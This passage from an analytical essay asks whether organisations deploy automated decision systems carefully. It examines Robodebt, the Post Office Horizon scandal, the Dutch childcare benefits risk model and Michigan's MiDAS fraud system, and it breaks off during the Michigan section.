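Decision-makers act on the probability p that they believe, which can be badly wrong. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals, had warned that freezing weather made the launch too dangerous. Thiokol's managers first agreed with them, then overruled them after NASA officials objected to a delay. NASA's management told the inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

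For a harm of $5 billion, the engineers' figure gives an expected cost of $50 million and the managers' figure gives $50,000. Anyone who believed the lower figure would launch for almost any gain, even if they bore the whole loss. NASA was risking its own people and would itself suffer from a disaster, so a low s is a poor explanation of the launch. The incentives view explains it better, because schedule pressure seems to have affected how managers judged the risk.

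Inventors who risk their own lives show the same weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer who died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. They attribute much of the recklessness they see in AI companies to optimism and to growing used to high risks, neither of which depends on other people bearing the harm.

Luck can also hide a danger. In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Accidents, Normal* reports that the US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but each time the other conditions for a catastrophe were missing. A plant owner who judged the risk by the number of deaths would have greatly underestimated it.

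### Welfare claimants and air passengers

Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, applied a version of the view that caution depends on who bears the harm to public administration. In *Extreme poverty and human rights*, Alston (2019) argued that many welfare recipients are so poor and powerless that governments impose conditions and intrusions on them that better-off people would never accept. He found that several important systems had started without a proper legal basis, including a Dutch risk-scoring system and India's biometric identity scheme, which covered more than 1.2 billion people by 2019. Without a law to debate, legislators and the public had less chance to object before the launch.

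Objecting afterwards is hard too. Alston wrote that claimants increasingly have to prove to the state that they deserve help, often online. In 2019, 22% of the UK population lacked essential digital skills. If few people can complain effectively, an agency bears little of the harm its mistakes cause, so its s is low even when the total harm is large.

Virginia Eubanks, who has written a book about automated welfare in the United States, makes a similar point in Knowledge at Wharton's *How algorithms worsen inequality*. She says governments have spent 50 years trying out digital systems on people who have "a low expectation that your rights will be respected", and that the systems' designers are now turning to benefits for the middle class. One way to test her view is to see whether agencies become more careful when they move the same kind of system from poor people to richer ones.

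Neither scholar made that comparison systematically. Alston drew on about 60 submissions from governments, academics and campaigners in 34 countries, which can reveal problems but not measure how common they are. He also reports that digital welfare systems have often come with deep budget cuts, so the desire to save money could by itself explain the carelessness, whoever bears the loss. Agencies also do not always keep faulty systems. Sweden's employment service had to withdraw one in 2018 because up to 15% of its decisions had probably been wrong.

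According to *Why Ships Keep Crashing*, a discussion on the maritime forum gCaptain, Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents* argued that air travel is organised in a way that reduces errors and shipping in a way that produces them. Members of Congress fly, investigators can easily identify the victims of a crash and those responsible, and the victims have access to courts. Sailors have lower status and are poorly organised, while the victims of a toxic spill are anonymous and may fall ill much later. The comparison suggests why an industry that endangers influential people might be unusually careful, but it does not isolate the effect of who gets hurt, because pilots also have a strong union and frightened passengers can stop flying.

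### What the three views predict

Each view predicts something different about the four kinds of deployer.

| Deployer | Organisations are careful | Incentives override caution | Caution depends on who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare agencies | Trials on real claims, gradual expansion, a quick halt when errors appear | Hasty launches when ministers want savings | Care to avoid overpaying claimants, little care to avoid false debts or accusations |
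| Trading firms | Thorough tests, loss limits and a fast way to stop | Fewer checks when competitors are about to move | Tight limits on the firm's own losses, looser ones on harm to the wider market |
| Aircraft makers | Strict testing even under commercial pressure | Less testing when a competitor has a new model | Strict testing while regulators and courts can make the maker pay |
| Armies | Use of proven systems only, with effective limits or human control | Fast deployment and shorter checks in wartime | More care for their own soldiers than for foreign civilians |

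Evidence from welfare agencies does little to distinguish between the two sceptical views, because both predict that these agencies will be careless. The kinds of error an agency tolerates are better evidence. An agency rushing to save money might make mistakes that cost it money as well as mistakes that cost claimants money, whereas an agency that ignores only other people's losses should be much better at catching the mistakes that cost it money.

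Trading firms are a harder test for the who-pays view, because a faulty program can cost its owner a fortune. If a firm ruined itself by skipping a cheap check, then having to bear the loss was not enough to make it careful. Supporters of the view could reply that the firm underestimated p, but they would need evidence of what its managers believed. For aircraft makers, the most informative years are those when a maker is trying to catch up with a competitor, because all three views predict care when it is under little competitive pressure.

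Predictions about armies are less certain. Narayanan and Kapoor leave armies out, so the prediction that armies will be careful comes from Pinker's broader claim about technology. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that war could push armies to deploy advanced AI hastily, but they call this "plausible but highly conditional", partly because armies also want reliable and predictable weapons. Armies may not be careful even when their own side is in danger. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces and found that safety lost out to group interests, production pressures and "macho" values.

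The who-pays view would be untestable if its supporters decided after each scandal that the deployer's share of the losses must have been low. They have to estimate that share beforehand, from facts such as whether victims can sue, who pays compensation and whether the decision-makers use the system themselves. A manager's share may also differ from the organisation's, since a manager who expects to change jobs before a failure comes to light has little to lose.

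The best way to tell the two sceptical views apart is to look at changes over time. If a deployer cuts its testing when a competitor appears, while its liability stays the same, that supports the incentives view. If it adds safeguards after courts start awarding compensation, while competition remains just as strong, that supports the who-pays view.

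## Did the people in charge know? Robodebt and the Horizon accounting system

A careless welfare agency would fit both sceptical views, so it matters more whether the officials understood what their system would do. If they didn't, better tests and franker advice should fix the problem, but more information would change little if they understood and went ahead anyway.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good case for this question because investigators have read the officials' emails. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the commission's overview. A second inquiry, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), examined the conduct of six people in detail.

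Robodebt is a nickname for several versions of one programme. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, designed and ran it. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law. Services Australia, which succeeded Human Services, dates the programme from early 2015 to late 2019.

### How the system produced a debt

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that help arrives when income is low. Recipients declared their earnings for each fortnight, but employers gave the tax office only a total for the year or for some period within it. For years, Human Services had compared the two sets of records and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Its staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, required employers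 to supply exact pay details.

Under Robodebt, a mismatch could become a debt without any of that work:

1. The system compared the tax office's figure with what the recipient had declared.
2. If they differed, a letter told the recipient to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole year.
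4. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid that fortnight, the system recorded an overpayment. It could also add a 10% penalty.
5. Human Services recovered the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

A simplified example shows what averaging does to somebody with irregular work. Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and lives on benefit for the other 13, correctly declaring no income. The year's total is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that the first A$150 of income is exempt and that each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. The system then calculates:

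- Overpayment per fortnight on benefit: (A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425
- Alleged debt: 13 × A$425 = A$5,525

The person owes nothing, but with the penalty, the demand would be A$6,077.50. The real benefit rules were more complicated, but the error is the same. If the employer had told the tax office that the job lasted exactly 13 fortnights, the system would have averaged the pay over only those fortnights and found no debt.

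Averaging can also hide a real debt. Under the same simplified rules, someone who is on benefit all year and earns A$300 every second fortnight should lose A$75 of benefit in each of those fortnights. The average is A$150 a fortnight, which is exempt, so the system would calculate no debt even if the person had declared no income.

Recipients had to prove the calculation wrong, for periods as far back as five years. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since closed. Even an honest reply could create a debt. The Royal Commission found that some people confirmed the annual income figure because it was correct, without being warned that the system would then average it.

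### What officials knew before the launch

The idea first appears in a Human Services minute of June 2014, in which an official named Jason Ryman wrote that the law was "not a barrier" to averaging, but that departmental policy allowed it only as a last resort, when staff could not get better information. Averaging was attractive because it could handle a large number of cases. By November, according to an email quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the department was finding about 260,000 people a year with mismatched records and had staff to review about 30,000. Mark Withnell, the manager responsible for compliance, expected savings of nearly A$1 billion over four years.

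One of the department's lawyers worried that the debts would be inaccurate and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. Ryman objected that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". Another official, Tenille Collins, later testified that the department and its lawyers had agreed that reviews and appeals would deal with inaccurate debts. Officials were therefore relying on recipients to catch the system's mistakes.

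The department also had its own figures. In a test on records for 2010–11, averaging produced a debt in 94% of cases. In December 2014 an analysis of 866,857 records found that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. That overall figure doesn't show how many individual debts were wrong, but it should have prompted somebody to check a sample against payslips. Instead, it went into a list of assumptions for the budget proposal.

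Social Services was much more critical. In November 2014 one of its policy officials, David Mason, advised that the method was "flawed" because the law required income to be assessed fortnightly. He could not see how anyone would defend such debts in a tribunal. In December a department lawyer agreed that the method might not be consistent with the law. Two officials who had attended the early meetings later testified that they had found the proposal laughable, or so bad that they wanted to swear. Neither told Human Services this at the time, and Social Services did not pass on its doubts until January 2015.

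The doubts reached ministers in February 2015. A brief to Marise Payne, the human services minister, and Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, reported Social Services' advice that the law would have to change. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the proposal and the necessary legal changes.

The version that a cabinet committee approved on 25 March did not mention averaging. It stated that no new law was needed and that the method of assessing income would not change. But it planned the same 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. According to the anti-corruption commission, Withnell had told two Social Services officials in late February that the revised proposal would not use averaging, and had removed the word from the document to support that claim.

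Before the first automated letter went out, officials had written down both the legal objection and the sign that averaging increased debts. Finding these problems took only legal advice and a spreadsheet.

### From 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week

Human Services ran pilots in 2015 in which staff handled the cases by hand but used the tax figures to raise a debt if nobody replied. Only about 40% of people made contact, so an automated version would probably apply averaging to most people. The Royal Commission found that the department went ahead without properly evaluating the pilots.

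The online system began with a limited release in July 2016, the last stage of which covered about 1,000 people. After the full launch in September, it sent 20,000 letters a week. The aim, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, was to start as many reviews in a week as the department usually completed in a year. This rapid expansion was the opposite of the gradual one that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and it happened just as the department removed the staff who used to check each case.

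The department removed them to save money. It also deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters, following advice on "behavioural insights", so that people would have to respond online. Nobody had tested the online screens on recipients, because the department had scheduled that for 2017. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted one job twice because an employer's name appeared in two forms. Many letters went to addresses that were years out of date. According to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017, 76% of everyone who had gone through the online process.

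Haste explains some of these faults, as the Royal Commission accepted, but staff had also given warnings. The public administration scholar Don Moynihan writes in *Robodebt* that compliance officers reported problems in early 2016, in person and in writing, and that managers dismissed them. He adds that the department measured success by gross savings rather than accuracy.

### Three years of warnings

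In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare groups, wrote to the minister explaining how averaging produced wrong debts. Newspapers soon published many examples, and one report described a young man's suicide. The anti-corruption commission records that Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme then, and that it instead attacked its critics in the media and insisted that nothing had changed.

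Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that Centrelink took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning in 2017, although she had already agreed to a payment plan. De Somerville, a former nurse, had just finished maternity leave.

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the tribunal explicitly ruled on 8 March 2017 that the averaging method was unlawful. Human Services complied with the tribunal's order in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal, though an appeal might have produced a more authoritative ruling, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level.

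The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or court ruling. The department sent this opinion to the Ombudsman but left out the 2014 advice. When he asked again, it sent the 2014 advice and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the scheme to meet the objection. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

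Social Services asked an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice in 2018. In the draft it sent in August, the firm concluded that the law did not allow averaging of this kind. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

The government stopped the practice only after people challenged it in the Federal Court. In March 2019 government solicitors told Human Services that it had no legal basis for the debt of Madeleine Masterton, who had taken her case to the court. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. It also asked for advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone. It also settled a second case,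 brought by Deanna Amato, in which the court declared that the averaged figures were not enough.

By then nearly three years had passed since the Council's letter, and 32 months since the tribunal's ruling. The timing fits the who-pays view fairly well. A loss at the tribunal affected only one debt, so the department could lose there repeatedly without putting the others at risk, whereas a loss in the Federal Court would have threatened every debt. A less cynical explanation is that officials really did disagree about the law until the Solicitor-General settled it, but that does not explain why they left the outside lawyers' draft unfinished for a year.

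### Counting the people and the money

Published totals of people affected by Robodebt differ because they count different things. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese referred to more than 500,000 victims in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, while the Australian Greens' *Robodebt* gives 453,000 people the government told they owed money. Fewer people received refunds, since many had not paid.

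| Figure | What it counts | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500,000 people | "Victims", without a definition | Albanese |
| 453,000 people, A$1.7 billion | Everyone with an asserted debt, and the total asserted | Australian Greens |
| 381,000 people, A$746 million | Refunds of money that people had paid | Royal Commission |
| A$1.751 billion | Debts that the government cancelled | Royal Commission |
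| About 430,000 debts, over A$720 million | Refunds, counted by debt instead of by person | LSJ |
| Almost A$112 million | Compensation from the 2020 class action, on top of refunds | LSJ |

The cancelled debts already total about as much as all the debts asserted, so adding the refunds to them would probably count some debts twice. Moynihan's figure of A$1.8 billion for the "settlement" is much larger than the compensation victims received, so it must include refunds or cancelled debts.

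The Australian Greens cite a Royal Commission finding that Robodebt cost the government A$565 million more than it brought in. The department had overestimated the number of debts and their average size, and it had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries when the online system failed. This counts against the simplest form of the who-pays view, because pressure to find savings quickly better explains errors that hurt both claimants and the budget.

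### What two commissions concluded about knowledge

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. Its inspector then found that the NACC's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy took over the case. The NACC published the results on 11 March 2026 in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026).

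Two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 about averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct: Morrison, the former Human Services head Kathryn Campbell, and the officials Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because the law barred prosecutors from using important admissions the two had made to the commission.

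The two commissions disagree about Morrison. The Royal Commission held that he knew from the February brief that the law would have to change, so he should have asked why the March proposal stated the opposite. The anti-corruption commission replied that the proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission, that ministers relied on departments to settle such questions, and that he would probably have received a reassuring answer if he had asked. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed this as clearing him of misleading the cabinet.

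The anti-corruption commission agreed that there had been serious maladministration, so clearing someone of corruption did not mean finding that they had been careful. It accepted that Ryman and his manager honestly believed automatic averaging was no different in principle from the old last resort, and that Withnell may have come to believe it too. The commission blamed the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, an unrealistic timetable and pressure from a senior official, Malisa Golightly.

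Some of this ignorance was easy to avoid. In January 2015, Ryman asked the department's lawyers whether letters could require people to act online and whether the system could apply a result automatically if they didn't. He did not ask whether averaging was lawful, so the lawyers did not address it. The anti-corruption commission thought competent, independent legal advice would very likely have prevented cabinet from approving the scheme without a change in the law.

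That is good evidence that better information could have prevented the launch. A lack of information is a much weaker explanation for why the scheme continued after early 2017, when officials had press reports, tribunal rulings and later an outside legal opinion, and when one of them misled the investigator responsible for checking the scheme. People in charge also have a reason to avoid learning too much. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* argues that ministers can escape responsibility by saying that nobody advised them, while officials on fixed-term contracts are afraid to give unwelcome advice.

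In 2021 the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy, ruling on the Robodebt class action settlement, wrote that it should have been obvious to senior officials and ministers that many recipients did not have a steady income. He saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as "a stuff-up (even a massive one)" rather than a conspiracy. Even if he was right, the people in charge could easily have found out about the danger, which is enough to call the deployment reckless.

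### Compensation and new rules

In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, more than four times the compensation in the 2020 settlement. The new claim drew on evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered. Robodebt was very expensive for the government, but the payments came long after officials had designed the scheme.

The government says it accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle (Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek, *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*). Some of them have changed procedures that failed in 2015. The anti-corruption commission reports that the government has implemented the recommendations on budget proposals, which require each proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law and to include any legal advice on the point.

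Progress on automation itself has been slower. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms, and a body to audit them. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that was still before parliament that month. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require risk assessments and explanations, and would generally stop agencies from automating decisions that call for discretion. Wright's *No more Robodebt* (2026) adds that it would give people rights to human oversight and review. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General will lead the government's own effort.

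Carney thinks the reforms since Robodebt protect individual rights better and may help with systemic harm, though this is untested. He argues that they do little about the structural reasons why governments build such systems.

The Australian government's handling of another welfare system is an early test of whether it has become more cautious. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the employment department confirmed it would resume some of its most severe automated penalties. The department had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to follow social security policy. Suspending them was a clear improvement on Robodebt. The department says it is making the necessary IT changes and improving staff training, but welfare advocates object that it has not shown that it has fixed the unlawful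 decisions.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's records. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

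As with Robodebt, the accused had to disprove a computer's figure without access to the evidence. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody showed otherwise, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults. Horizon's errors were also harder to spot than Robodebt's flawed income averaging. Most branches' accounts balanced most of the time, so a manager could sincerely believe that a shortfall was theft.

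That excuse grew weaker as evidence of faults accumulated. In 2010 Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected the accounts of about 40 branches. They warned in a written note that news of it could affect court cases in which sub-postmasters were disputing Horizon's data. That October the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, who blamed Horizon for the shortfall at her branch. The jury convicted her without hearing about the bug, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

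In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The High Court ruled in 2019 that Horizon had contained errors that could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more.

A public inquiry under the retired judge Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate. He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. The volume deals mainly with the harm to victims and their compensation, and defers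 detailed findings about who was responsible.

The Post Office's response to Clarke's advice is the best evidence of how it acted on what it knew. After receiving the advice, it almost completely stopped bringing new prosecutions based on Horizon, so the warning did change its behaviour. But people already convicted could have used the advice to appeal, and their lawyers did not receive it until 2020.

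## Was the automation at fault, or the rules around it? Dutch childcare benefits and Michigan unemployment insurance

Robodebt's income averaging was both a harsh policy and a piece of automation, so that case cannot show which of the two did the damage. Some people think the policy does the damage in all such scandals. They argue that a cruel rule hurts claimants whether a person or a computer applies it, and that blaming the computer lets the politicians who wrote the rule escape blame. If they are right, these cases are mostly evidence of how governments treat poor people, and offer little evidence of whether organisations automate carefully.

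We can test the argument by asking whether officials applying the same rules without the software would have done the same harm, and whether the same software would have been harmless under milder rules. The Dutch and Michigan systems suit this test because their owners gave them very different amounts of authority. The Dutch model picked out benefit claims and officials decided what to do about them, while Michigan's computer decided about 40,000 fraud cases by itself.

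### How the Dutch model picked claims

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and reclaimed any overpayments it later found. In 2013 the media exposed a gang that had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The tax administration, whose benefits department ran the allowance, responded with more checks before payment. Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, it used a risk classification model to choose which claims for childcare allowance and housing benefit to check.

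The finance ministry explained the model to parliament in a letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021):

1. Staff gave the model thousands of claims that officials had already judged correct or incorrect.
2. The model calculated how well each of several dozen indicators separated the two groups, and weighted them accordingly. For childcare they included income, benefit debts, single parenthood, the number of children, the type of care, the distance from home to the carer, and whether the applicant was a Dutch national.
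3. Each month it gave every new or changed claim a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2.
4. Officials checked the claims with the highest scores, as many as they had time for.
5. Staff used the results of those checks, along with some randomly chosen claims, to retrain the model.

A claim scored higher if the applicant was not a Dutch national, though this alone could never put it at the top. Someone with both Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as Dutch. Staff had included the indicator because of the Bulgarian gang, and because in their experience foreign applicants made more mistakes. A deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013, the model's first year, and after hearing the department's explanation concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect.

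The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reached a firmer conclusion in July 2020. Its report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, found three violations of privacy law. The benefits department had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, and had used nationality both in the model and in separate searches for organised fraud. The authority ruled that both uses of nationality were also discriminatory, and it fined the tax administration in December 2021. The tax administration had told the authority in 2017 that it did not use nationality to select claimants for extra checks. Two years later, the head of the benefits department admitted that this answer had been incomplete.

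Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argues that the model made discrimination worse as it learned, in a "discriminatory loop". According to the ministry, however, the nationality indicator lost weight as the model saw more correct claims from foreign applicants, and the department removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer predicted errors. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) later conceded that another indicator, the age of the applicant's citizen number, was also linked to nationality, as it showed how long somebody had been in the country. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among the roughly 79,000 whose claims officials checked because of the model. This is partly because poorer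 families receive the largest allowances, so the figures alone do not prove that the model was biased, but the ministry could not rule it out.

The official who received a file knew neither its score nor why the model had picked it. Amnesty International counts this among the system's main faults. Hiding the score has some merit, because it keeps officials from deferring to it. But without knowing why a file was picked, the official had no particular error to look for and had to search the whole claim, and under the rules of the time almost any error was enough to take the allowance away.

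The department tested the model only narrowly. Staff checked that each indicator predicted errors, and later evaluated the model's technical performance and how much money it saved. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, they did not properly examine the model's overall results until late 2019. Management shut the model down for good in July 2020 because it did not comply with privacy law, and approved the required risk assessment in March 2021.

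### How a small error became a large debt

The rules applied after a check did much more harm than the check. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a parliamentary inquiry report from the Dutch House of Representatives, describes most of these rules.

When an official needed proof, the department wrote to the parent, and a parent who did not answer could lose the allowance. The law required a reminder first, with time to respond. The benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, studied old files in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), which two outside professors checked. The sample included 100 childcare claims that the model had selected and officials had then stopped. The department had sent a letter in 92 of these cases and received no complete answer in 88, but it sent a reminder in only six. Some parents may have had no proof to send, and the ministry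 admits that staff sometimes lost or failed to record documents that others had sent.

The next step was the "all or nothing" rule, under which the department could set the allowance for the whole year at zero if a parent had made any mistake, such as paying slightly too little of their own share of the costs. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000 and the allowance covers €10,000, but the parent pays only €1,900 of the remaining €2,000. An allowance based on the €11,900 actually paid would come to about €9,917, so the parent would owe about €83, but under all or nothing they owed the full €10,000.

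The department then decided whether the parent had acted with "malice or gross negligence". Parents given this label could not get a payment plan suited to their income. They had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, or €417 a month in this example, and the state could seize their car or force the sale of their home if they did not pay. In some periods, any debt above a certain amount was enough for the label. The all-or-nothing rule turned small mistakes into debts above that amount, so parents who had made them became alleged fraudsters.

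Figures from the two benefits are good evidence that these rules mattered more than the scoring. The department used the same kind of model for both, but officials were far more likely to apply the label to childcare claimants. Dienst Toeslagen counted 3,085 labels among 26,054 childcare claims selected by the model (12%), and 612 among 66,828 housing claims (0.9%). It suggests that the debt threshold may be a reason for the difference.

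Parents who went to court seldom got relief from the all-or-nothing rule, which the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld until October 2019. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the court upheld the rule even after its disastrous consequences were known, and apologised to parents in 2021.

The harsh rules came partly from the wish to automate. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on new laws, had recommended a clause that would let officials make exceptions in extreme cases. The cabinet refused. According to the parliamentary inquiry, it believed the department should run like a machine because it had so many payments to make. The department also had a financial incentive to be strict. In 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recovered that sum every year by cutting wrongly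 awarded benefits.

### Victims the model never selected

The model selected claims only before payment. Other staff checked claims after the end of each year, and a team called CAF, set up in 2013, looked for organised fraud. Accounts of the scandal often merge these operations into a single algorithm that labelled tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters.

CAF's investigations began with tips from sources such as the police or municipal health inspectors about childminding agencies with suspicious records. The department then stopped the allowances of parents who used these agencies, sometimes without warning and before investigating them individually. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 families in one such case. Staff chose the targets and wrote the database searches themselves, including searches by nationality, one of the practices that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens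 found discriminatory.

Some families were in trouble before the model existed. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* reports that in 2010 Gerda Deceuninck claimed for an extra half-hour of childcare to make up for a week in which she had claimed too little. The tax office ruled this fraud and demanded €1,500 a month from her and her partner, more than she earned. Penalties eventually raised the debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took the couple's two daughters into care.

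The model and the fraud hunts were partly connected. The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that CAF inquiries had not used the model, but corrected this four months later. A screening team that helped to start those inquiries had received risk scores and could pass them on. The accounting firm PwC examined the sharing of scores and found in 2023 that the sharing had not directly led the department to cut or stop anyone's allowance. But *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the Dutch House of Representatives' report on a second parliamentary inquiry, concluded that sharing unsubstantiated scores had made the harm worse.

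The model had selected more than 80,000 people for either benefit, and by January 2024 the state had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims. Some of these victims may have been harmed because of a different check, so the number harmed because of the model could be lower. It could also be higher, because the state went on recognising victims after that date.

The 2024 study of old files also compared claims that the model had selected with claims that the department had checked because the allowance was large. In the childcare samples, the state had recognised 146 of 500 people in the first group as victims and 145 of 500 in the second. Dienst Toeslagen had filled both samples with equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased allowances, so the similar totals are not strong evidence that the model made no difference. The comparison shows that officials treated people much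 the same after either kind of selection, but not whether the model exposed more people to that treatment. The agency also did not judge whether the model had selected the right people.

### Who was to blame, and who was a victim

The 2020 inquiry examined what ministers and senior officials had known, but its remit did not cover risk profiles. It found that the state had breached basic principles of the rule of law and that the department had mostly been wrong about the parents it accused. The government resigned in January 2021. In 2024, a second inquiry blamed all three branches of the state. It said parliament and the cabinet had made bad laws, the agencies had acted unlawfully, and the courts had failed to protect people. It also criticised the use of data, including risk profiles that made certain groups more likely to come under suspicion.

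Both reports therefore give considerable support to the view that the rules were at fault, since parliament passed the law without a hardship clause and the model did not cause that omission. But the second inquiry also found fault with the technology. According to the benefits agency's summary of the findings, the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and nobody had corrected it for bias.

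The number of victims is now in dispute. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) reports that the state has compensated 44,000 people. It cites an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose seven sources said in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 had not been victims. The state had recognised these parents as victims because the tax office had supposedly stopped their allowance without sending a letter, which gave them no chance to respond. But the office's records showed that many had received one. The parents in question were each paid at least €30,000, so if the sources are right, the mistaken payments total at least €600 million.

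The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. It had assumed that the letter records were incomplete and had chosen to believe the parents. Earlier in 2026, government auditors confirmed that the records were accurate. Until someone reassesses the files, we cannot safely treat the 44,000 people compensated as the number harmed. The same doubt applies to the 5,500 recognised victims among the people the model had selected.

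Dutch courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, according to DutchNews.nl. That figure does not show how many would have stayed at home without the debts. By the start of 2024, children had returned home in 23 of the 722 families that had asked for help getting them back.

At the end of 2024, the benefits agency was testing a new selection model for housing benefit in a second pilot. This time, it planned to finish the privacy and human rights assessments before using the model routinely.

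### How Michigan's computer found fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency gave its software much more authority. Government Technology reports that the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) worked without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and reopened cases dating back to 2007.

The software checked what claimants had told the agency against what employers had reported, and many of the differences it found were innocent. Northern Express describes a woman named Martin who worked part-time while receiving benefits. She was paid every two weeks but had to report weekly income, so she halved each payment. Her employer reported what she had earned in each week, and MiDAS classed the mismatch as fraud. She took a year and a half to clear her name and learned what the accusation was based on only at the end.

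Quarterly wage reports led to another kind of error. They could make people appear to have hidden income in weeks when they had no work, much as Robodebt's yearly averages did.

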